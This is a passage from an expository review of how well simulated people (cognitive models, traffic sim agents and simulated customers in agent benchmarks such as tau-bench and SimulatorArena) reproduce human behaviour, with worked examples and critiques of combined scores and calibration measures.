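Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, in *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2017), distinguish a model's predictive performance from its generative performance. Predictive performance is how well the model forecasts the data, typically each response given what came before. Generative performance is how well the model reproduces the behaviour of interest when researchers simulate it. They argue that a model should be rejected if it cannot produce an effect that people show, even if it predicts better than every rival.

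Comparing log losses can only show that one model is better than another, and both may be wrong in the same way. A simulation can rule out a model without comparing it to another, and can also show what is wrong with it. In one example, people saw a sequence of up to 16 images and judged which of two categories the sequence came from. One model assumed that people combine the images perfectly and then make random slips in the final choice. Another assumed that people make a small error with each image.

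The second model had the better predictive score. In simulations, its choices became more variable as sequences got longer, as people's did, because it adds error at each step. The first model adds error only at the end, so its choices were equally variable for short and long sequences. Palminteri's team note that only the rejection of the first model is final, because later experiments may reveal effects that the second can't produce either. In their survey of papers from leading journals, up to 82% of the modelling studies reported no simulations.

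A model that just repeats the last choice shows how much the two kinds of performance can differ. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often, and after 50 trials the machines swap payout rates. A person plays the first machine for 55 trials, notices the change and plays the second for the remaining 45. A model that gives a 98% probability to the person's previous choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. Its log loss is 0.06, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

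When the model plays by itself, starting with the first machine, it switches at random on 2% of trials, regardless of rewards. The probability that it is on the first machine is 57% at trial 50 and 51% at trial 100. However long it plays, it will never favour the better machine after the swap, although the point of the task is to notice the swap. The Overcooked clone that had a good log loss but never delivered a soup had a similar fault.

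How accurate a model must be when it runs on its own output depends on its use. An agent that sees each human action before predicting the next can use a model that goes wrong only when it runs without those observations. A practice partner for training and a simulated user of an AI assistant both have to produce their own behaviour for an entire session. A planner that looks several steps ahead is in between, because after the first step it relies on actions the model has generated.

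### Centaur left to make its own choices

Binz and colleagues ran Centaur in this way on three tasks, feeding its own responses back into the text. On the horizon task it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and it explored uncertain options to a similar degree. On the two-step task, people differ in whether they plan ahead or simply repeat what was rewarded, and Centaur's simulated players showed the same mix. In a third task, participants had to predict either other people's choices in economic games or those of an artificial player. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% about the artificial player, which mirrored the human results. (Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives the 64% as Centaur's accuracy across a series of experiments, but it comes from this one game.)

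Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, came to a less favourable conclusion. They also used three tasks and measured both kinds of performance in each. One was a version of the slot-machine task with a swap after trial 50. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama did. When it played by itself, however, it adapted to the swap only weakly and less than Llama did, and in some runs it kept playing the first machine to the end. The "participants" in this task were a simple learning program rather than people, so the result is weak evidence about human likeness.

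The other two tasks used human data. On the horizon task, Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as the specialised model. When it made choices on its own, they did not depend on how many choices remained, and they did not improve over the trials as people's did. The third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. Participants match each card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and have to work out from feedback which rule applies. The rule changes without warning. Centaur made far more errors than people, both by sticking to a rule after negative feedback and by dropping a rule that was working. A specialised model with four parameters was better than Centaur at both prediction and simulation.

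The two papers report conflicting results on the horizon task, but they measured different things. Binz and colleagues tested whether average rewards were within 3 points of each other, which is a generous margin. Random choices earn 50.0 points in the version of the task that Hou used. If the versions are comparable, a player who chose at random would also come within 3 points of the human average. The similar level of exploration is better evidence, since random choice wouldn't produce it. Namazova and colleagues tested how choices changed with the number of choices remaining, the effect the task is designed to measure. Their test is more demanding, and the weak horizon effect in Minitaur's predictions is consistent with their result.

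Whether such faults matter to a psychologist depends on what the simulated participants are for. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) tests their use in developing theories. AI agents designed experiments, and Centaur supplied 25 synthetic participants for each. The researchers then checked the resulting theories against ten experiments with people, and report that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. This suggests that imperfect simulations can still be useful for generating ideas, if researchers then test those ideas on people.

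### Acting well and predicting people

Hou compared how well models predict people with how the models behave when making their own choices. The study focused on "System One" models, which companies might use to make quick decisions inside larger programs. These models return a choice from a list, with probabilities, and no written reasoning. Three of the benchmark's 24 established psychology tasks measure both prediction and behaviour. Hou also tested Minitaur and two general-purpose language models for comparison.

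On the card-sorting test, Nox had the highest accuracy of any model when acting, but it predicted people worse than a uniform guess did, with a log loss of 1.552 compared with 1.386.

| Card sorting | Log loss on people's choices | Accuracy when acting | Keeps a wrong rule | Drops a right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 50.0% | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| Learning model fitted to people | 0.840 | 48.9% | 9.5% | 4.6% |
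| Nox | 1.552 | 32.1% | 32.5% | 11.9% |
| Minitaur | 1.344 | 28.2% | 21.9% | 14.6% |
| Laya | 1.462 | 25.5% | 15.2% | 18.2% |
| Random choice | 1.386 | 25.0% | 17.1% | 17.1% |

Nox's accuracy was the highest of the seven open models, but it was still much closer to chance than to human accuracy. The table therefore shows that a model can be slightly better than others at a task and worse at predicting people, not that it can master the task and still fail to predict them. The only model that did well at both was the small one that psychologists had designed for this test and that Hou fitted to 300 participants. Where such participant data exist, a specialised model may be the better choice.

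The error columns also show how a single pattern can mislead. Laya kept a wrong rule less often than Minitaur did, which looks more human but was not a sign of flexibility. Laya's accuracy was close to chance, and random choice did almost as well on this measure because a player who ignores the rules rarely sticks to any of them.

How a model's probabilities are turned into actions also makes a large difference. When Minitaur always took its most likely option, its accuracy was 34.3% and it kept a wrong rule 48.5% of the time. When it sampled from its probabilities, its accuracy was 27.1% and it kept a wrong rule 16.9% of the time. The same model can therefore seem to persist with wrong rules or to choose almost at random, depending on the method. Sampling was the right way to get human-like mistakes in the chess example, but it only works if the probabilities are good, and Minitaur's were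 barely better than uniform in this test.

The most striking failure was in Mouselab, a planning task in which participants can uncover hidden values along several routes before one is chosen. Minitaur, Laya and two other models, Intern and CLM, stopped at once in every episode without uncovering any values, and earned nothing. All four had also predicted people's choices in this task worse than a uniform guess, so the result doesn't show that good predictors can act badly. Intern usually predicted people better than chance on other tasks, so its failure would have been more surprising to someone who had seen only those results.

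Two features of the set-up may have contributed. "Stop" was always the first option on the list, so some models may have preferred it for its position. Uncovering values was also free for the models but not for the people, which makes the rewards a poor measure of human likeness. The general-purpose model Qwen uncovered nearly everything and earned the most, 17.4 points, but its log loss on people's choices was 2.464, worse than the 1.634 for a uniform guess.

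On the horizon task, by contrast, Nox was the best of the open models at both predicting people and earning rewards. It earned 56.2 points, while a learning model fitted to people earned 54.6. The higher score is an advantage for an agent that should make good decisions, but it would be a fault in a model meant to stand in for people.

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a model responds to harder conditions as people do. In one learning task, participants had to remember the correct response to either two or six pictures. People were right 80% of the time overall, and their accuracy was 12.7 percentage points lower with six pictures than with two. Nox was right 86.3% of the time overall, but its accuracy fell by only 4.8 points. Minitaur's accuracy fell by 11.3 points, close to the human figure, but it was right just 49% of the time overall. Each model would pass a check on one of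 these two measures, although neither behaved like a person.

### Simulating several seconds of traffic

In driving, reproducing whole stretches of behaviour means simulating how all the vehicles in a scene move together. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a public competition for programs that do this. A simulator for testing self-driving cars needs simulated road users that respond to the car's actions. Montali and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, define realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. A simulator that always produced the single most likely future would therefore fail.

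Each entry receives one second of a recorded scene and has to simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, with ten updates a second. According to *UniMM* (2025), which describes the procedure, the organisers compare the simulated futures with the recorded one on nine measures:

- **Movement:** speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration.
- **Interaction:** distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision.
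- **Road-keeping:** distance to the edge of the road and whether a vehicle leaves it.

The 32 futures serve as an estimate of what might have happened. For a simplified example, suppose a real car was travelling at 12 metres per second at a certain moment. If 8 of the 32 simulated versions of that car have a speed in the same narrow range, the simulator gave the real speed a probability of about 25%. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the calculation as a negative log-likelihood, so it is log loss applied to features of a drive instead of to single actions. The final score is a weighted average of the nine results:

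$$M = \sum_{j=1}^{9} w_j\, m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the result on measure $j$, $w_j$ is its weight, and $M$ lies between 0 and 1. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because irreducible error lowers the score.

The winner of the first competition, *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), scored 0.517. The realism score depends on all the simulated futures, and the entry whose closest simulated path was nearest to the real one did not get the best score. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 on the 2024 version for SUMO, a conventional traffic simulator. Results from different years may not be comparable, so the increase since 2023 is not a reliable measure of progress.

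*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) gives more recent results for three kinds of simulated driver. Drivers trained purely by self-play scored 0.68, and their speeds, accelerations and distances from other objects were the least realistic. Adding a small amount of human data to keep self-play closer to human driving raised the score to 0.725 and improved every measure. Further human data made little difference. A version of SMART, a model that imitates recorded traffic, had learned from 52 days of human driving and scored highest, at 0.755. However, it collided more often and completed fewer drives than the drivers trained with self-play and human data.

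### What a combined score can hide

A weighted average allows realistic movement to make up for unrealistic crashes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that collisions have a quarter of the total weight. No collision occurred in the recordings, so a simulator whose cars crash in 10% of its futures gets 0.90 on that measure, and one whose cars crash in 2% gets 0.98. If the first averages 0.70 on everything else and the second 0.66, their totals are

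$$0.25 \times 0.90 + 0.75 \times 0.70 = 0.75$$

$$0.25 \times 0.98 + 0.75 \times 0.66 = 0.74$$

The first simulator ranks higher, although its cars crash five times as often. A developer using it to test a self-driving car would have to work out which crashes were the self-driving car's fault. For someone studying motorway traffic flow, small errors in speed might be the bigger problem. No single set of weights suits both purposes, so the separate results are more useful than the total.

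The score also treats each measure separately. Suppose a recorded driver brakes on half of all occasions, always because another car is merging. A simulator in which the driver brakes equally often, but at random, could match the recorded distributions of speed and acceleration almost perfectly. Time to collision would reveal part of the error, because it combines speed and distance. But none of the nine measures directly tests whether one driver responded to another.

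That response is usually the important part for an agent. In the tests with altered manoeuvres described earlier, SMART caused far more collisions once the self-driving car followed its own path. A model that is highly realistic in the standard setting therefore needs a separate interactive test before anyone relies on it.

### Testing driver models for specific patterns

Some researchers instead check whether a driver model reproduces particular behaviours of human drivers. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, point out that developers of self-driving cars often build a driver model into the car's planner and demonstrate the result in a simple simulation without checking the model against natural driving. If the simulated drivers follow the same assumptions as the planner, the demonstration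 will go well even if real drivers don't follow them.

One proposal is to test a model of driver behaviour at two levels, using comparable situations extracted from recorded traffic. The tactical level is the choice of manoeuvre, such as whether to change lane or stay behind a slower car. The operational level is how the driver carries it out, through steering and changes of speed. A model may overtake when people would but swerve abruptly, or it may drive smoothly but never overtake. The average distance between predicted and real paths combines both kinds of error in one number.

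They tried this on a driver model from an existing planner. Like the structured model in the merging simulation described earlier, it assumes that drivers maximise a reward, which it infers from recorded driving. The driver model's operational behaviour was inconsistent with that of the human drivers. This is another reason to be cautious about the structured model's good results, which came from simulated drivers.

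Srinivasan and colleagues took a similar approach to neural networks in *Beyond RMSE* (2022). RMSE, or root mean square error, measures the distance between predicted and actual paths, giving extra weight to large errors. The researchers first listed ways drivers might affect one another on a motorway and confirmed that these patterns appear in a well-known set of traffic recordings. They then applied the same analysis to the paths predicted by three networks trained on those recordings. Palminteri and colleagues also recommend checking the human data first, because failing to reproduce an effect counts against a model only if the effect appears in that data.

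The networks reproduced the simpler patterns, such as the car that was ahead in position and speed usually going first at a merge. They had trouble reproducing courtesy lane changes, in which a driver moves over to make room for someone joining the motorway, and lane changes made to keep an advantage over another car.

A model can fail to predict a rare courtesy with little effect on its average distance error. If 2% of drivers move over by 3.5 metres to let a car join the motorway and the model predicts that nobody does, its average error rises by only 7 centimetres. In heavy traffic, those drivers could provide most of a self-driving car's opportunities to join. The car will wait too long if its model never predicts courtesy, though predicting too much of it would be dangerous.

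Pattern tests, like the hand-written tests for Overcooked agents, cover only what somebody thought to look for. A model that passes them has certain human features but may lack others. The tests are most useful when they cover patterns that the agent's decisions depend on, such as drivers making room for a car that joins a motorway, and when researchers report how often the model shows each pattern as well as whether it does. Frequency matters because a simulator in which every driver gives way would pass a test for courtesy but still be a bad model of traffic.

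## Can simulated people replace real ones in tests of AI agents?

Simulated users can help developers compare AI agents cheaply, but they can't yet replace people in tests of how often an agent succeeds or which users it fails. In two studies from 2026, people replaced the simulated customers in a standard benchmark. They wrote differently from the simulators, and the agents' success rates changed. An earlier study found that simulators ranked AI assistants much as people did. These results are compatible because a test with simulated users can rank agents correctly even if it overestimates every agent's success rate.

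### How τ-bench works

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for customer-service agents. It has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. A language model plays the customer and receives instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for a full-size, backlit one with clicky switches, and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no such keyboard, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

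The agent has company policies to follow and tools that read and change a database of orders. It has to find out what the customer wants by talking to them. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program then decides whether the agent passes. The final database must match the one correct result for the task, and the agent's messages must contain any information the customer was supposed to get.

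The result therefore depends on the simulator as well as the agent. If the simulated customer forgets to mention the thermostat, the agent fails the task even if it did everything the customer asked.

A simulator used to test AI agents has to follow its instructions. It also has to talk like a person, because an agent that handles clear, complete requests may not handle vague ones. And it should lead developers to the same conclusions about the agents as tests with real people would. A simulator can do one of these things without the others. One that recites the whole task in its first message may follow its instructions but sound nothing like a customer, while one that types convincing fragments may forget part of its task. Either could still rank two agents correctly if its faults affect both agents equally.

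### Customers from four countries

Seshadri and colleagues first varied the model that played the customer and kept GPT-4o as the agent. Over the 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers who tested two agents with different simulators could easily mistake this gap of almost 9 percentage points for progress. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since there were only three runs with each customer model.

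They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. To select the tasks, they had run the benchmark five times with GPT-4o in both roles and picked three tasks at each level of success, from none of the five runs to all five. Each participant did four tasks. The researchers measured the mismatch between people and simulators with a calibration error:

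$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_i w_i \left| h_i - m_i \right|$$

Here $h_i$ is the agent's success rate with people on tasks at difficulty level $i$, $m_i$ is its success rate with simulated customers, and $w_i$ is the share of people's conversations at that level.

The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50% of the time with simulated customers on the same tasks. These averages are close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it never succeeded with simulated customers, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. The calibration error was 15.1 percentage points.

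Some of this error would have appeared even with perfect simulators, because five runs give only a rough estimate of a task's difficulty. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it fails all five runs a third of the time. So tasks the agent failed all five times would tend to go better in any repeat, whoever played the customer. When the researchers reran the simulations with an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. They attribute this to the new instruction, but some tasks would probably have moved without it.

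Task selection is much less likely to explain the differences between groups of people, because all the groups drew on the same 18 tasks. The table gives the results for participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Calibration error (points) | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
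| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

The agent's success rate differed significantly between speakers of the two American dialects, but the differences between countries were not statistically significant. Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50% is about right for the first group and more than 10 points too high for the second. The gap between dialects was widest among people over 55 (52.1% compared with 33.4%), although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The researchers compared White speakers of one dialect with Black speakers of the other, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from other differences between the groups.

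Giving the simulated customer a typical first name and a city from the participants' country did not reliably reduce the calibration error. The error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 for Kenya.

The researchers also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of the simulated ones, and the agent alone for 24% and 49%, respectively. A developer who studied only simulated failures might focus on the agent's errors and overlook its trouble with unclear or incomplete requests. However, the participants were paid to act out somebody else's shopping problem. People who want their own money back may be more careful, so they could cause a smaller share of failures.

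### 31 simulators and 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the United States on all 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. Three different people did each task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ.

The simulators were wordier, more polite and more uniform than people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Polite expressions appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of people's. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one participant typed only those. GPT-4o answered the same question in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished the task in three turns, while the person took eight.

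The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" by supplying complete information and cooperating even when the agent makes mistakes.

A lower success rate does not by itself show that a simulator is more realistic, though, because an agent can fail when the simulated customer is realistically vague or when it has lost track of the task. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, describes work in which assistants did considerably worse with simulators trained on real users' messages, and presents this as exposing hidden weaknesses in the assistants. Zhou and colleagues tested four models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour and found that the agent did worse with all of them than with people, which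 they attribute to the models' difficulty in following complex instructions.

Zhou and colleagues combine six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover behaviour, one covers success rates and one covers survey ratings of the agent. People score 92.7 when the researchers compare one group of participants with another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. The separate results are more informative. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. But its calibration error, which measures how far its success rates differ from the participants' at each level of difficulty, was 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. For this measure, the researchers set a task's difficulty by its average success rate across all the simulators, which largely avoids the problem with using five runs.

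The human data may also be tidier than real customers' behaviour, because the researchers kept only conversations that passed a language model's screening for poor role-playing. In a check on 51 conversations, the model rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject odd but genuine behaviour, the true gap between simulators and people is larger than the measured one.

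Instructions to behave more like a person had mixed effects. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

### Simulators as judges

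Some developers also have the simulator rate the agent after the conversation. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 fill in the same survey as the participants about the same conversations. On a three-point scale of how human-like the agent seemed, its ratings were on average 1.11 points higher than the participants', more than half the length of the scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again. But it was slightly less likely than the participants to rate the agent as having completed the task, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings would not correct them.

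Simulated users sometimes give lower ratings than real people. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant Rufus, then had a simulated "twin" of each person repeat the tasks. The twins reported lower satisfaction than the people did. They agreed well with people on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9 (1 is perfect), but only about 2% chose the same product. The F1 score may be less impressive than it looks, because a rule that always predicted a purchase would also score 0.9 if 82% of the shoppers had bought something.

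τ-bench's automatic check disagreed with people too. Among the conversations that failed the check, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study considered 70.6% successful. Among those that passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. This doesn't prove that the check was wrong. A customer can't see the database and may be happy with an agent that changed the wrong order or broke a company policy. On the other hand, the check can fail an agent that solved the problem in another acceptable way, and later audits found faults in some of the tasks. A developer needs both kinds of evidence, because an agent can satisfy a customer without doing the job correctly, or do the job correctly and leave the customer annoyed.

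### Does the simulator follow its instructions?

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures the simulator's instruction-following separately from the agent's success. It uses 375 tasks from newer versions of τ-bench, covering telecoms, airlines, retail and banking. For each task, a language model turned the simulator's instructions into an average of 5.7 criteria. The fidelity score is the share of conversations in which the simulator met every criterion that applied. This standard is strict, since a simulator that met each criterion 97% of the time, independently of the others, would score only about 84%.

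They tested seven simulators with the same agent, GPT-5.5.

| Simulator | Fidelity score | Agent's success rate | Cost of simulator per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4% | 79.6% | $0.056 |
| Gemma 31B | 84.5% | 73.7% | $0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.8% | 78.4% | $0.184 |
| Gemma 26B | 75.9% | 72.0% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 72.0% | $0.006 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 61.2% | 77.9% | $0.025 |
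| GPT-5.4 mini | 59.9% | 64.4% | $0.014 |

The agent's success rate varied by 15.2 points depending on the simulator, so the problem remained even with an agent much newer than GPT-4o. A high success rate also does not mean that the simulator worked properly. The simulators Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same fidelity score, but the agent's success rate was 13.5 points higher with Qwen3.6. The simulator had broken at least one of its instructions in 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded.

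The simulated customers' most common fault was giving information before the agent asked for it. One telecoms customer, for example, opened the conversation with a name and phone number. Volunteering information lowered the agent's success rate by only 4.3 points on average, compared with 51.5 for straying from the goal. But when the agent succeeded with a customer who had volunteered information, it made about one fewer tool call, so it passed an easier test than the benchmark's designers intended.

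GPT-5.5 would probably have asked for most of this information anyway, which may be why early disclosure made little difference to its success. A weaker agent that fails to ask could benefit much more. The study tested only one agent, so it can't show whether simulators that disclose information early narrow the gap between good and bad agents.

The fidelity score has its own weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and graded the conversations. In the telecoms tasks, a program could check whether the simulated customer had carried out the required actions on its phone. Of 54 conversations in which the customer missed a required action, 23 were graded as meeting every criterion. A simulator that follows its instructions perfectly also isn't necessarily realistic, since many real customers give their name and number before anyone asks.

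### Does the simulator sound like a person?

In *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the simulator's only task is to write like a real user. The researchers took 795 real conversations from four public collections and had a language model describe what each user wanted and how they behaved. Six simulators then played these users. The assistant could see the original conversation and kept the new one close to it, so the simulator and the real user faced much the same situation. Other language models judged how human the simulated messages sounded, and the researchers used simple statistics to compare the variety of words.

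Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored as the most human-like, but Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge. Scores can vary widely between judges. When GPT-4o simulated users on one collection, its average similarity to real users ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81 depending on the judge. Hathidara and colleagues also compared Claude's judgements with those of human annotators and found rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.70 for the similarity score, so Claude is useful as a judge but far from interchangeable with human annotators.

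In another test, the judge compares a real conversation with a simulated one and picks the one whose user seems more human. A perfect simulator would win half of these comparisons. On one collection, Claude won 84% when it received only a short phrase about the topic and 62% when it received the full description of the user. With the short phrase, it was slightly less similar to the particular user it was playing (0.19 compared with 0.21). A rate of 84% means that the judge could tell the two apart but usually mistook the simulator for the person, so a higher win rate isn't always better, although the main results treat it that way. The judge seems to associate human writing with traits that real users often lack.

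### How a ranking can survive wrong scores

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of simulators. The researchers collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants, either on a maths problem or on a document such as an email or blog post. The people rated each assistant from 1 to 10. Simulated users then worked with the same assistants, and GPT-4o rated the results. For each task, the researchers compared the people's average ratings with GPT-4o's across 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and maths difficulty (three levels) or document type (three kinds).

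With a plain prompt, the rank correlation between human and simulated ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the simulator had a profile of the user, including details such as typical message length and how they gave feedback. A simulated conversation cost about $0.10, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for a real one. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from using GPT-4o as the rater, since its ratings of the real conversations had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents.

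To see how this fits with the errors in τ-bench, let $h_i$ be agent $i$'s score with people and write its simulated score as

$$m_i = h_i + b + d_i$$

where $b$ is the simulator's average bias and $d_i$ is any extra advantage or disadvantage for this agent. If agent 1 is really better than agent 2, the simulator ranks them correctly as long as

$$d_2 - d_1 < h_1 - h_2$$

The average bias $b$ cancels out. Suppose two agents succeed with people 55% and 45% of the time. A simulator that makes every task easier might give 70% and 60%, which are both too high but in the right order. But if the weaker agent fails mainly because it doesn't ask for details, a simulator that volunteers them could raise that agent's score to 75%, ranking it above the stronger one.

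Rankings are therefore safest when the agents differ a lot. The assistants in SimulatorArena ranged from small open models to GPT-4o. In the document task, people rated the two Phi-3 models lower and the rest about equally. If those two fill the bottom six of the 27 places in both rankings and the order is otherwise random, the correlation still averages 0.52. A correlation of 0.70 is clearly better, but much of it may come from identifying the two weakest assistants.

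Dou and colleagues later used their best simulators to compare 18 assistants. Seventeen of them received average ratings between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction quality in the document task, so a small bias towards one assistant's style could change most of the ranking.

The user profiles may also have made the results look better than a developer could expect with a new product. A language model extracted each profile from the real conversation that the simulator then imitated. If someone complained repeatedly because the assistant was poor, the profile could describe a critical user, which would make the simulated conversation more likely to get a low rating too. Taking each profile from a conversation with a different assistant would rule this out.

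Training may bring simulators' ratings closer to people's. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that its trained simulators matched the human ratings in SimulatorArena more closely than prompted models did. But the simulators rated conversations that people had already had, so the experiment doesn't test whether they can hold a realistic conversation themselves.

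### Can the tests detect a bad simulator?

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested measures of simulator quality by deliberately making a simulator worse in ten ways. For example, they had it pursue a different goal, stop too early, approve broken work or favour one agent. They then checked whether its scores fell on measures adapted from SimulatorArena and two other projects.

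Each set of measures detected only five or six of the ten faults, and none detected favouritism towards one agent. The combined scores rated simulators that approved broken work above the normal ones. Ending conversations too early could also improve a score. The normal simulator sent more messages than real users, so shortening its conversations made their length more realistic, even though the simulated user left before checking the work.

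The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, but this is limited evidence because they chose both the faults and the measures, and counted a fault as detected if any one measure fell reliably. In their more useful comparison of six simulators, the one from SimulatorArena agreed best with the reference ranking of agents, but a different one behaved most like real users, both on average and in individual conversations. A simulator that ranks agents well may therefore not produce conversations realistic enough to show why an agent fails.

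### Simulated partners in Hanabi

The same questions arise when the simulated person is a teammate rather than a customer. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints. A good partner has to work out what the other player means by a hint, which depends on that player's habits.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built human proxies from a large collection of human games so that researchers could test agents without recruiting players each time. They released only 3,079 of the games, to encourage methods that learn from little data. The proxies stay on a controlled server. If developers could download them, they could train an agent directly against the proxies and exploit their faults, much as an agent trained with a clone in Overcooked adapts to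 that clone. Keeping the proxies private makes comparisons between agents fairer, but doesn't make the proxies play more like people. The most direct way to validate them is to have the same agents play with the proxies and with people, and see whether the results agree.

An earlier experiment with real players suggests that the proxies' skill level would matter in such a comparison. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents and a group of human experts each played with a range of unfamiliar partners. Both agents did better than the experts overall, but the agents tended to do best with non-experts, while the experts had a clear lead when playing with other experts. The groups were small and the standard errors were large. If the pattern is real, proxies that all play like experts could make an agent look worse than a human partner, even though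 the agent would be the better partner for most people.
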